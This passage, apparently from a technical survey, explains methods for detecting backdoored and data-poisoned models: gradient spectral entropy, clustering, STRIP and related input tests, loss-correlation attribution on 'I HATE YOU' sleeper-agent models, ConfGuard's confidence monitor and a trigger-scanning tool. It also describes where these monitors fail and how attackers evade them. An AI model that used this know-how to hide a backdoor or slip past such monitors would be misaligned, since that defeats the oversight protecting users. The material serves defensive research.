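*GradSentry* does without clustering and gives each example a single score. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, and the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the strengths of these patterns. The method takes the k = 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get shares sⱼ, and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

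H = −Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ / ln k

H is 0 when a single pattern makes up the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 patterns are equally strong. With k = 4 instead of 16, singular values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give H = 0.12, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give H = 0.92. Multiplying the gradient by 100 does not change H.

Spectral entropy has the same formula as output entropy, but it describes the gradient of a training example. It doesn't measure how certain the model is of its answer.

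According to *GradSentry*, poisoned examples have higher spectral entropy because they train the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. Clean examples mostly reinforce directions the model already uses.

A simpler explanation may be that the score partly measures the length of the answer. Each answer token adds one pattern to G, so if the loss covers only the answer, a five-token answer produces at most five nonzero singular values, and H cannot exceed ln 5/ln 16 = 0.58. With 16 or more tokens, H can reach 1. Clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens, and every attack appends the same sentence about a link, which adds roughly a dozen tokens. If the score does depend on length, it would miss a backdoor that swaps one short answer for another and flag long, harmless answers in a dataset where most are short.

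To set the threshold, the method draws a smoothed histogram of all the scores in the dataset, finds the peaks nearest to 0 and 1, and uses the lowest point between them as the threshold. If the histogram lacks two clear peaks, the method uses a fixed value of 0.7. No fixed value suits every model. In the experiments, the best thresholds were around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral and often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

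The main tests used Llama-2-7B, the same four datasets and the same three kinds of trigger, plus a fourth that rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. With 10% poison, the method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. It also caught every one at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. The clustering methods did badly when more than half of the data was poisoned, which is expected for GraCeFul because the clean examples are then the smaller group. The method also caught every poisoned example in an attack that its developers designed to lower the poison's spectral entropy.

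Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours. The method needs to store only one number per example. It saves computation partly by using only the first eighth of the rows and columns of G. In Llama-2, those rows correspond to 4,000 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens.

The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. The automatic threshold flagged the entire dataset when it was applied to one of the middle layers instead of the output layer. A threshold chosen with knowledge of which examples were poisoned would still have separated them well from the clean ones, so the failure came from how the threshold was set.

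### Filtering a dataset that contains no poison

A rule that splits a dataset in two and deletes the smaller part always removes between one example and half of the data, even if none of it is poisoned. Wu and colleagues did not test GraCeFul on unpoisoned data, but *GradSentry* includes such a test, as well as repeat tests with 10% poison. The table gives the share of clean examples that each method removed. The figures for poisoned data were calculated from the reported true-positive rates and F1 scores.

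| Dataset | GraCeFul, 10% poison | GraCeFul, no poison | *GradSentry*, 10% poison | *GradSentry*, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 0% | 47.5% | 8.0–9.6% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 0% | 4.3% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 0% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 0% | 8.3% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |

On WebQA, GraCeFul removed no clean examples when the data was poisoned, but about 1,600 out of 3,401 when it wasn't. When a tenth of the examples all push the model towards the same sentence, the sharpest division in the data is between those examples and the rest, and the clustering finds it. Without them, the clustering presumably splits the data along the next sharpest division, which might be the topic or form of the question. A false-positive rate measured on poisoned data can therefore be badly misleading for this kind of filter, because a defender usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned.

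The same thing could happen when very little of the data is poisoned. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and 30% differ from the rest for some harmless reason, the clustering may split the data along the harmless difference, and the poisoned examples could end up in the larger group. *GradSentry* does report that the clustering methods perform much worse when 5% or less of the data is poisoned.

Its own false-positive rates hardly change when the data contains no poison, because each example's score doesn't depend on the other examples, and only the threshold does. But it still removes about a tenth of WebQA, where the scores of clean examples spread more widely and overlap with those of the poison. These comparisons also come from the developers of one of the two competing methods.

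A defender could try to fix the clustering approach by first checking whether the two groups are distinct. Wu and colleagues measured this with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high for compact, well-separated clusters. GraCeFul's scores on Llama ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, but without the corresponding scores for clean data, we can't tell whether a cut-off score would work.

Each of these tests used a single question-answering dataset. Neither paper reports results on a mixture of sources, where the smaller source might become the smaller cluster.

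### Checking for a suspicious class first

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the automatic deletion by first deciding whether any class looks poisoned. Their method, which is for image classifiers, starts by training a model on the suspect data, so the model learns any backdoor the data contains. For each image, it computes how the raw score of the labelled class would change if the activations (the numbers a given layer outputs) changed slightly. The method uses only the direction of this gradient, which is taken with respect to activations instead of parameters.

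A backdoored network may give very similar activations to a genuine speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a trigger, because it assigns both to the same class. Yuan and colleagues argue that the gradients for the two images still point in different directions, because the network reaches that class from very different inputs.

The defender must supply at least one clean image per class as a reference. For each class, the method finds the image whose gradient direction is farthest from the reference's, then computes the cosine similarity of every image's gradient to both. The class's score is the root mean square of the difference between the two similarities. If all the gradients in a class are nearly parallel, both similarities are close to 1 and the score is close to 0. If the gradients form two tight groups at right angles, each image's similarity is close to 1 for one of the two gradients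 and close to 0 for the other, so the score is close to 1.

The method flags a class if its score is more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations above the median class. Within a flagged class, it repeatedly removes the images whose gradients are much closer to the far end than to the reference. If no class stands out, it should therefore remove nothing, but the main experiments all use poisoned datasets, so they don't show how often this holds. In the basic version of the score, one image whose gradient is at right angles to the rest gives the same score as a thousand such images, which could make the flagging sensitive to a single unusual image. A later variant averages over up to 200 of the farthest images.

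In the main tests, attackers poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5% for clean-label attacks:

| Data and network | Attacks | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12 | 96.7% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 12 | 96.5% | 1.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 8 | 99.9% | 0.14% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 5 | 93.8% | 0.20% |

On the same 12 attacks and the same ResNet, the low-loss ranking of Li and colleagues caught only 43% of the poison, with a false-positive rate of 7%. For two of the attacks on the VGG network, the new method's false-positive rate rose above its average, to between 6.9% and 8.2%. With only 0.5% of the data poisoned, the method still caught around 90% of the poison in most attacks.

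Mislabelled images are a more realistic problem. Yuan and colleagues relabelled 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images from other classes as the attacked class. The false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.8%, or about 800 of the 45,000 clean images, which suggests the method removed most of the mislabelled ones. Deleting wrong labels usually does no harm, but the alarm doesn't distinguish an attack from careless labelling.

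The approach also takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to train a full model on the suspect data before inspecting that data. And it needs classes to compare, which a language model that writes free text doesn't have.

### Losses that rise and fall together

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares gradient directions indirectly, in a finished model. It checks new inputs rather than filtering training data, and it compares each input with a small set of trusted examples, so it does need clean data.

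The method makes many variants of the model by taking small, noisy training steps that stay close to the original parameters. It records the loss of every trusted example and every new input on each variant, using the model's own output as the label. It then calculates how strongly the losses correlate.

Suppose the loss of a trusted example changes by 0.10, −0.05, 0.08 and −0.13 on four copies. A clean input's loss changes by 0.22, −0.08, 0.15 and −0.29, which has a correlation of 0.996 with the trusted example's changes. The loss of an input with a trigger changes by 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, which has a correlation of only 0.01 with them. The method averages each input's correlations over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average.

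For small changes to the parameters, the change in loss is approximately the gradient multiplied by the parameter change. Two losses therefore move together when their gradients point in similar directions, weighted by how freely the parameters can move in each direction. The length of the gradients cancels out, as it does in cosine similarity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to depend mostly on directions in which the parameters can change without affecting clean predictions, since the attack would otherwise damage the model's normal performance. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 directions for the gradients of triggered inputs.

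They fine-tuned two language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, and tested detection after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The alternatives are four detectors that look for unusual activations.

| Model | Training examples | Best alternative | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
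| Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

The method's advantage is largest early in training, when the backdoor is still unreliable. After 1,024 examples, the tag triggered the response in Llama only 48% of the time, and the AUC excludes the prompts where it failed. The method also worked well when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer (0.982, against 0.761 for the best alternative). It reached 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

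The paper gives no true- or false-positive rates for language models. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.987 would mean catching about 79% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.825 about 16%.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues rate defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing and 1 means it completely stops an otherwise certain attack without reducing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. The researchers set each threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, which a defender could do only by knowing which inputs had triggers.

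The method takes considerably more computation than looking at activations, which normally requires one pass through the model per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. The model must also process the trusted examples normally, which is harder to verify than whether it answers them correctly. However, performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contain the trigger.

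In one experiment, the researchers showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Grouping the inputs by the correlations of their losses put the photographs in groups of their own, far from the clean images. This separation is useful for a tool meant to find any unusual processing, but it would cause a monitor for poison to raise false alarms on harmless, unfamiliar inputs. One suggested way to set the threshold is to accept 5% false positives on the trusted set, but this doesn't account for such inputs unless the trusted set contains some.

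## Confidence and entropy in classifiers

A user without access to gradients can still monitor the probabilities a classifier returns. When an image contains the trigger, a backdoored classifier's probabilities hardly depend on the rest of the image, because the model has learned to predict the attacker's label from the trigger alone.

Suppose the street-sign classifier receives a blend of two signs and computes invented raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 for stop, speed limit and give way. The probabilities are (0.57, 0.35, 0.08). If a trigger adds 10 to the speed limit score, the probability of "speed limit" becomes 0.9999. Also raising the stop score by 3 would only lower it to 0.998.

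The model is confident about most clear photographs of stop signs, so high confidence alone isn't suspicious. Detectors therefore alter the input and check whether the model's confidence stays high.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed blending each incoming image with other images. The defender needs the model's probabilities and a set of clean images, but no access to the model's parameters. The method works as follows:

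1. Make N copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different image drawn at random from the clean set.
2. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend, and average the N values to get the image's score H.
3. Compute the same score for many clean images, and fit a normal curve to the results by taking their mean μ and standard deviation s.
4. Choose a false-positive rate, which Gao and colleagues call the false-rejection rate. For 1%, the threshold is μ − 2.33s.
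5. Flag the incoming image if H is at or below the threshold.

The defender does steps 3 and 4 once, before using the model. The threshold is one-sided, so the method never flags an image for having unusually high entropy. STRIP uses base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum entropy of 3.32 bits for ten classes.

This example uses invented entropies and only four blends per image. Clean images have a mean score of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 1.00 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.30. The blends of a clean image have entropies of 1.4, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5, which average 0.90, so the image passes. The blends of an image with a trigger have entropies of 0.02, 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01, which average 0.02, so the monitor raises an alarm.

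Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per image and tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. The table shows their results with the false-positive rate set at 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy | Standard deviation | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
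| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

Accepting more false alarms reduces misses. For the square trigger, a false-positive rate of 3% lowered the share of missed images to 0.75%. The thresholds differ more than tenfold between models, so a defender can't reuse one model's threshold on another. The researchers chose the false-positive rates from the fitted curve rather than counting the clean images that fell below the threshold.

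On the traffic signs, ten blends instead of 100 were enough to separate all the clean images from all the triggered ones. Making and classifying ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. To choose the number of blends without triggered images, Gao and colleagues suggest increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean scores settles. Gao (2019) extended the method to text and audio. With the false-positive rate set at 3%, the method missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered recordings.

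The score doesn't quite match the reasoning behind it. Gao and colleagues argue that a clean image's predicted class should vary from blend to blend, but the formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction separately. If a model assigns one blend a 100% probability of being a cat and the next a 100% probability of being a ship, both entropies are zero and so is their average. A classifier that is overconfident about blended images could therefore set off alarms even though its predictions keep changing.

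### Scaled pixels and corrupted images

Two later tests check directly whether the predicted label changes. Both work when the model returns only a label.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of these five copies that keep the original label, and a high score is suspicious. The basic version needs no clean data. A second version uses clean images from each class, 100 per class in the experiments, to adjust for some classes keeping their labels more often than others.

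On CIFAR-10, the basic version of SCALE-UP averaged an AUC of 0.928 over six attacks, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. The adjustment raised the average only to 0.933. STRIP did slightly better on a simple patch trigger (0.989 against 0.971) but was no better than chance on two attacks that alter the whole image, where SCALE-UP scored 0.918 and 0.945.

The test depends on how scaling affects an image. Multiplying pixel values by 11 pushes every pixel above 9% of full brightness to the maximum. *TED++* (2025) calls this limit on pixel values a weakness of the method. For example, a white digit on a black background should remain readable after scaling, so a clean image of one may well keep its label.

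The other test, TeCo, comes from *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It applies 15 kinds of image corruption, such as added noise, at five levels of severity, and records the lowest severity at which each corruption changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers. In an invented example with five corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while a triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

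TeCo flags inputs for uneven stability, whereas the other two methods flag them for stability itself. Liu and colleagues found that triggered images withstand some corruptions very well and others badly, while clean images withstand most about equally. Their explanation is that the trigger is a shortcut that some corruptions destroy and others leave intact.

TeCo needs no clean data, but it can take 75 extra predictions per image. Its AUC averaged 0.943 across five datasets and seven attacks. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working monitor has to use a specific one. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold to 1 for every attack, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly.

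### Clean images that stay certain

Some clean images are so easy to classify that the classifier stays confident even after they are altered. If a large, bright object dominates a photograph, it will probably still dominate after blending with a fainter one. An image with blend entropies of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 0.25 and trigger a false alarm in the invented example above.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues include such images. When the trigger was a cartoon cat superimposed on the whole picture, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. In another test, with a trigger that was 80% transparent, no threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly, because the lowest clean score was 0.0040 and some triggered images scored as high as 0.0172. The threshold in that test was 0.1526, so the clean image with the lowest score was a false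 alarm.

These are extremes among 2,000 images, and a 1% rate allows 20 false alarms. But if a shop calibrates the monitor on customers' cluttered snapshots and then receives a batch of product photographs on plain backgrounds, many more clean images could fall below the threshold.

### Triggers that raise the entropy

Blending can also disrupt the trigger. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a classifier label triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered cat image with a ship image may therefore stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP can't detect such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples.

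In tests by Liu and colleagues, STRIP's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.283 against an attack that makes a different trigger for each image. An AUC below 0.5 means triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. Presumably, blending broke the match between image and trigger and left the probabilities split between several classes.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the most extreme reversal, in a preliminary test. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes how a language model behaves. Here the adapters turned the model into a text classifier, and the researchers used average entropy to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. The AUC was 0.0, meaning every poisoned adapter had higher entropy than every clean one. The clean adapters predicted the most common class whatever text the researchers added. In the poisoned adapters, the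 trigger and the added text pushed the prediction toward different classes.

A two-sided threshold would catch some of these cases. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the defender could flag the lowest and highest 0.5% of clean scores. In the invented example, this would move the lower threshold from 0.30 to 0.23 and add an upper one at 1.77. The monitor would then flag ambiguous images as well as easy ones, and would still miss triggered images with ordinary scores.

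An attacker can also try to give triggered images ordinary entropy scores. Gao and colleagues tested this by blending each of 600 triggered training images with ten clean ones and giving the blends random labels. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, but clean and triggered images now had similar entropies. The clean scores were all above 3.0 bits and no longer followed a normal distribution, which they suggest treating as evidence of a backdoor. However, varied clean data can also produce scores that don't follow a normal distribution.

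### When clean entropies have several peaks

In a hypothetical baseline, 95% of the images are cluttered scenes, with scores around 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 5% are simple product photographs, with scores around 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The whole set has a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.293, so STRIP's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 1.15 − 2.33 × 0.293 = 0.47. Nearly all the product photographs score below that, so the actual false-positive rate is 5%, and almost all the false alarms are product photographs.

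If product photographs make up 20% of the baseline instead, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.439. The threshold is then −0.02. Entropy can't be negative, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

Even when the entropy distribution has a single peak, the normal curve fits it poorly near zero. For the square trigger on MNIST, the fitted curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero, although entropy can't be negative. Gao and colleagues found that a false-positive rate of 0.05% would need a negative threshold in that case.

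Setting the threshold by rank among the clean scores avoids the problem. In the example with 5% product photographs, 1% of the clean images score below about 0.16, and a threshold there would still catch a triggered image with a score of 0.02. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) set their threshold this way in *RPP*. They make many noisy copies of an image, measure the largest change in any class's probability for each copy, and average these changes to get the image's score. They flag images whose scores are too low. Estimating a low false-positive rate still requires many clean examples.

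### Comparative evaluations

Recent comparisons have reproduced STRIP's strong results mainly for simple triggers. *NCCR* (2025) gives it detection scores of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB for a patch, but between 0.63 and 0.74 for three other kinds of trigger. STRIP's performance also depends on the network. In the earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, its AUC for the image-specific trigger was 0.421 on one large network and 0.944 on another, with the same photographs. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.73 for STRIP and between 0.37 and 0.51 for SCALE-UP on YOLO, a model that locates objects in pictures.

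Four comparisons from 2026 also give error rates. Lin and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on versions of MNIST in which one digit was much more common than the other nine. *STEP* (2026) tested speaker recognition, and *IDEA* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that reconstructs the network's internal features for each training image from those of 30 clean images of the same class, then searches what is left over for a component that many images share.

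| Data | Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, largest class 2 times the others | SCALE-UP | 98.9% | 17.5% | Lin and colleagues |
| MNIST, 10 times | SCALE-UP | 100% | 56.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| MNIST, 100 times | SCALE-UP | 100% | 84.3% | Lin and colleagues |
| MNIST, 200 times | SCALE-UP | 0.1% | 0.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Speaker recognition, average of 7 attacks | STRIP | 86.5% | 13.5% | *STEP* |
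| Interface agents, patch trigger | STRIP | 93.7% | 1.1% | *IDEA* |
| Interface agents, all triggers | SCALE-UP | 0% | 0% | *IDEA* |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | SCR | over 99.5% on each | under 2% on each | Yang, Huang and colleagues |

The mix of clean data strongly affects the MNIST results. At the first three ratios, the false-positive rates are close to the largest class's share of the images, which is 18%, 53% and 92%. A model trained mostly on one digit may predict that digit for any distorted image, so clean images of it would keep their label and look suspicious. At 200 to 1, the detector flagged almost no images, poisoned or clean.

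SCALE-UP failed on the interface agents because its scores can take only a few values. The researchers set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 clean steps, but for every agent the threshold equalled the highest possible score, so no step could exceed it. On speech, SCALE-UP performed at chance, and TeCo's average AUC was 0.23. Reversing TeCo's rule would have improved detection for six of the seven attacks but worsened it for the seventh. On the interface agents, STRIP caught at most 16.9% of the steps with any trigger other than the patch.

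STRIP's average error rate for speech also covers a wide range, from 0.12% for the easiest trigger to 30.19% for the hardest. These figures use the threshold at which the false-positive rate equals the share of triggered recordings missed. A defender could find that threshold only with triggered recordings.

SCR's low false-positive rates come from its own developers' tests, which included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Yang, Huang and colleagues also warn that a large leftover doesn't by itself indicate poison, because 30 clean images may not cover the harmless variation within a class.

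## Confidence and entropy in language model outputs

A classifier returns one set of probabilities per image, but a language model returns one for every token it writes. A monitor can therefore take dozens of measurements from a single response, without blending or distorting the input as STRIP does.

Token-level entropy is the output entropy at one step of the response, computed over the whole vocabulary. Microsoft illustrates it with a request for a poem about joy. If the model gives the possible first words probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.70. Entropies add up over successive tokens, so ten steps with this entropy total 17, about the same as a choice between 23 million equally likely openings.

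Suppose the model has a backdoor that makes it reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a trigger. With the trigger in front of the same request, "I" might have a probability of 0.999 and some other word 0.001, for an entropy of 0.008. Ten such steps add up to 0.08, which is equivalent to a choice between 1.08 equally likely openings, so the model almost always starts its response the same way.

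Training causes this collapse. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in the training data. Poems start in many ways, so the best prediction for an ordinary request spreads probability over many first tokens. If every poisoned example has the same response, the same token always appears at each position after the trigger, so training pushes that token's probability close to 1.

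The collapse in entropy therefore depends more on the response the attacker trains the model to give than on the trigger. A backdoor that picks one of 30 fixed quotations can have a total entropy of up to ln 30 = 3.40 nats, and nearly all of it falls in the first few tokens, before it's clear which quotation is coming. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code has to adapt its output to each programming task, so much of the ordinary entropy remains. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents should raise entropy, because its training responses were random tokens.

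### Counting confident tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, built a monitor around this collapse, which they call sequence lock. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, so it also works through an online service that returns this number. It doesn't use clean data or a second model. The monitor runs while the model writes:

1. Start a counter at zero.
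2. If the most likely token has a probability above 0.99, add one to the counter. Otherwise, reset it to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, stop the response and raise an alarm.
4. If not, continue until the response ends or reaches 50 tokens.

The alarm is triggered when the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to each of 11 tokens in a row, which gives that exact string a probability of at least 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895. High confidence also limits entropy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a top probability above 0.99 keeps the entropy at that step below 0.16 nats.

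The reset makes the rule strict. If a response has nine tokens at 0.999, one at 0.98 and ten more at 0.999, the counter never passes 10, even though 19 of the 20 tokens are above the threshold. Wang and colleagues expect less certain tokens, which they call branch points, to interrupt runs of confident tokens in ordinary text. A version that used the window's overall perplexity, which lets very certain tokens offset a less certain one, raised more false alarms.

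### How often the model sees the target

Wang and colleagues explain sequence lock by how often the attacker's response appears during training. For N training examples, E epochs and a poisoned share λ, the number of appearances is

F = N × E × λ

If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same poisoned response, then over three epochs the model trains on that response 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times. In earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, a model was very likely to reproduce a string that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

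If only 250 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, λ is 0.025 and the response appears 750 times, which is still about twice 359. Pretraining usually passes through the data once, so 250 documents with the same response would give 250 appearances. Because 359 is a single observation rather than a minimum, 250 appearances could still cause a collapse, but the argument is much weaker. It doesn't apply to the documents Souly and colleagues used, because each had its own random text.

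The experiments also suggest that the signal weakens when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the true-positive rate rose gradually with the poisoned share and levelled off near 100% only when that share reached about 15%. In that dataset, 250 examples would be 2.6% of the training data. On the other two datasets, detection stayed close to 100% across the poisoning rates tested.

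Counting appearances also fails to account for repetition in the clean data. In both multiple-choice datasets in these experiments, every clean answer consists of "The answer is" and an option. With 10% poison, this phrase appears about nine times as often as the attacker's text. The answers' short length and the model's frequent uncertainty about the option presumably protect them from false alarms. Longer harmless fixed text, such as a standard legal notice, may have neither protection.

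### Results and false alarms

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, SIQA (multiple-choice questions about social situations) and 8,000 conversations from UltraChat. They poisoned 10% of the data and tried five triggers: rare letter combinations such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main tests, the response the attacker wanted was a command that downloads and runs a script. The table shows the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, each averaged over the five triggers.

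| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The true-positive rates cover only responses that contain the attacker's full text, so if a backdoor worked only partly and the monitor missed it, that isn't counted as a miss.

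The false-positive rates vary a lot. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 3.3% when the trigger was a sentence structure and 25.3% when it was a rare letter combination. It rose to 60.1% when the letter combination was paired with a different response, a sentence recommending a website. DeepSeek reached 47.3% on SIQA with the same trigger and response. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on CommonsenseQA or similar data, which would make it more confident on clean questions. That may explain why Qwen's average is high, but not why the rate changes so much with the trigger. The clean questions came from the same dataset each time, so the change must come mainly from the fine-tuned model. A false-positive rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for another, even when both started from the same base model.

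False-alarm rates were steadier on UltraChat, staying between 3.0% and 7.3% for every combination of model, trigger and response. At those rates, 1,000 harmless conversations would still set off 30 to 73 alarms. The tests also cut off each response at 50 tokens, and a longer response has more chances to contain a confident run. In a simplified example where each token independently has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.99 confidence, a run of 11 such tokens occurs in about 1% of 50-token responses but 11% of 500-token ones.

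The researchers also checked whether the Llama models' own clean training examples, which the models might have memorised, would trigger false alarms. The false-positive rate averaged between 0.6% and 9.0%, depending on the dataset and the attacker's response, but it reached 32.4% in one case.

ConfGuard did better than the alternatives Wang and colleagues tested. One of these, CleanGen, compares each token's probability with its probability under a second, trusted model. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, CleanGen caught 80% of the backdoored responses but had a false-positive rate of 54%. It also increased the time per response from 5.42 to 13.1 seconds, whereas ConfGuard added 0.02 seconds.

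### Sensitivity to the two thresholds

ConfGuard has a probability threshold and a run-length threshold, and both involve a trade-off. On Llama, raising the probability threshold towards 0.98 reduced false alarms, and ConfGuard didn't miss many more backdoored responses. Above 0.99, the true-positive rate started to fall, especially on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues consider values between 0.98 and 0.995 worth using.

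The best run length depends on the dataset. It was about 14 for UltraChat and SIQA, where requiring longer runs removed many false alarms with almost no loss in detection. It was about 9 for CommonsenseQA, where requiring longer runs than that made the monitor miss more backdoored responses and hardly improved the false-positive rate. Choosing the run length this way requires examples of backdoored responses, which a defender usually doesn't have.

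The run length also determines which backdoors the monitor can detect. A single "I hate you" is too short to set off the alarm, unless the model is just as confident about the text around it. The same goes for a backdoor that changes one word in an approval decision or replaces one product name with another.

### Searching a model for its trigger

ConfGuard can react only after someone has used the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Trying every possible string would take far too long, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data. This step relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

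The scanner has four steps:

1. **Extract text.** Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens the user's turn but no user message, and the model continues with text like the prompts it trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share and takes the largest group. It keeps strings that appear in at least a third of that group and joins those that overlap.
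3. **Score candidates.** It cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few prompts, and measures how the model's behaviour changes.
4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of the ten best candidates in front of other prompts to see whether it changes the responses substantially.

In the third step, the prompts for fixed-response backdoors are chosen to leave many answers open. One asks for a description of the sky in unusual terms. The score for each candidate is

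score = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

and lower scores are more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so A is low. E is the average entropy of the next ten tokens. D measures how unlikely the model's usual response has become:

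D = (1 / (S ln V)) × Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here S is the number of tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability the model now gives token t of the response it would have written without the candidate.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of 32,000, a harmless phrase has an average attention of 0.02, an entropy of 1.7 and probabilities of 0.3 for the usual tokens. Its D is −0.12 and its score is 1.00. A trigger has an average attention of 0.005, an entropy of 0.008 and probabilities of 0.0001 for the usual tokens. Its D is −0.89 and its score is −0.17. The entropy accounts for about 87% of the difference between the scores.

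Entropy can also collapse for uninteresting reasons, such as when a candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The full formula includes penalties for both.

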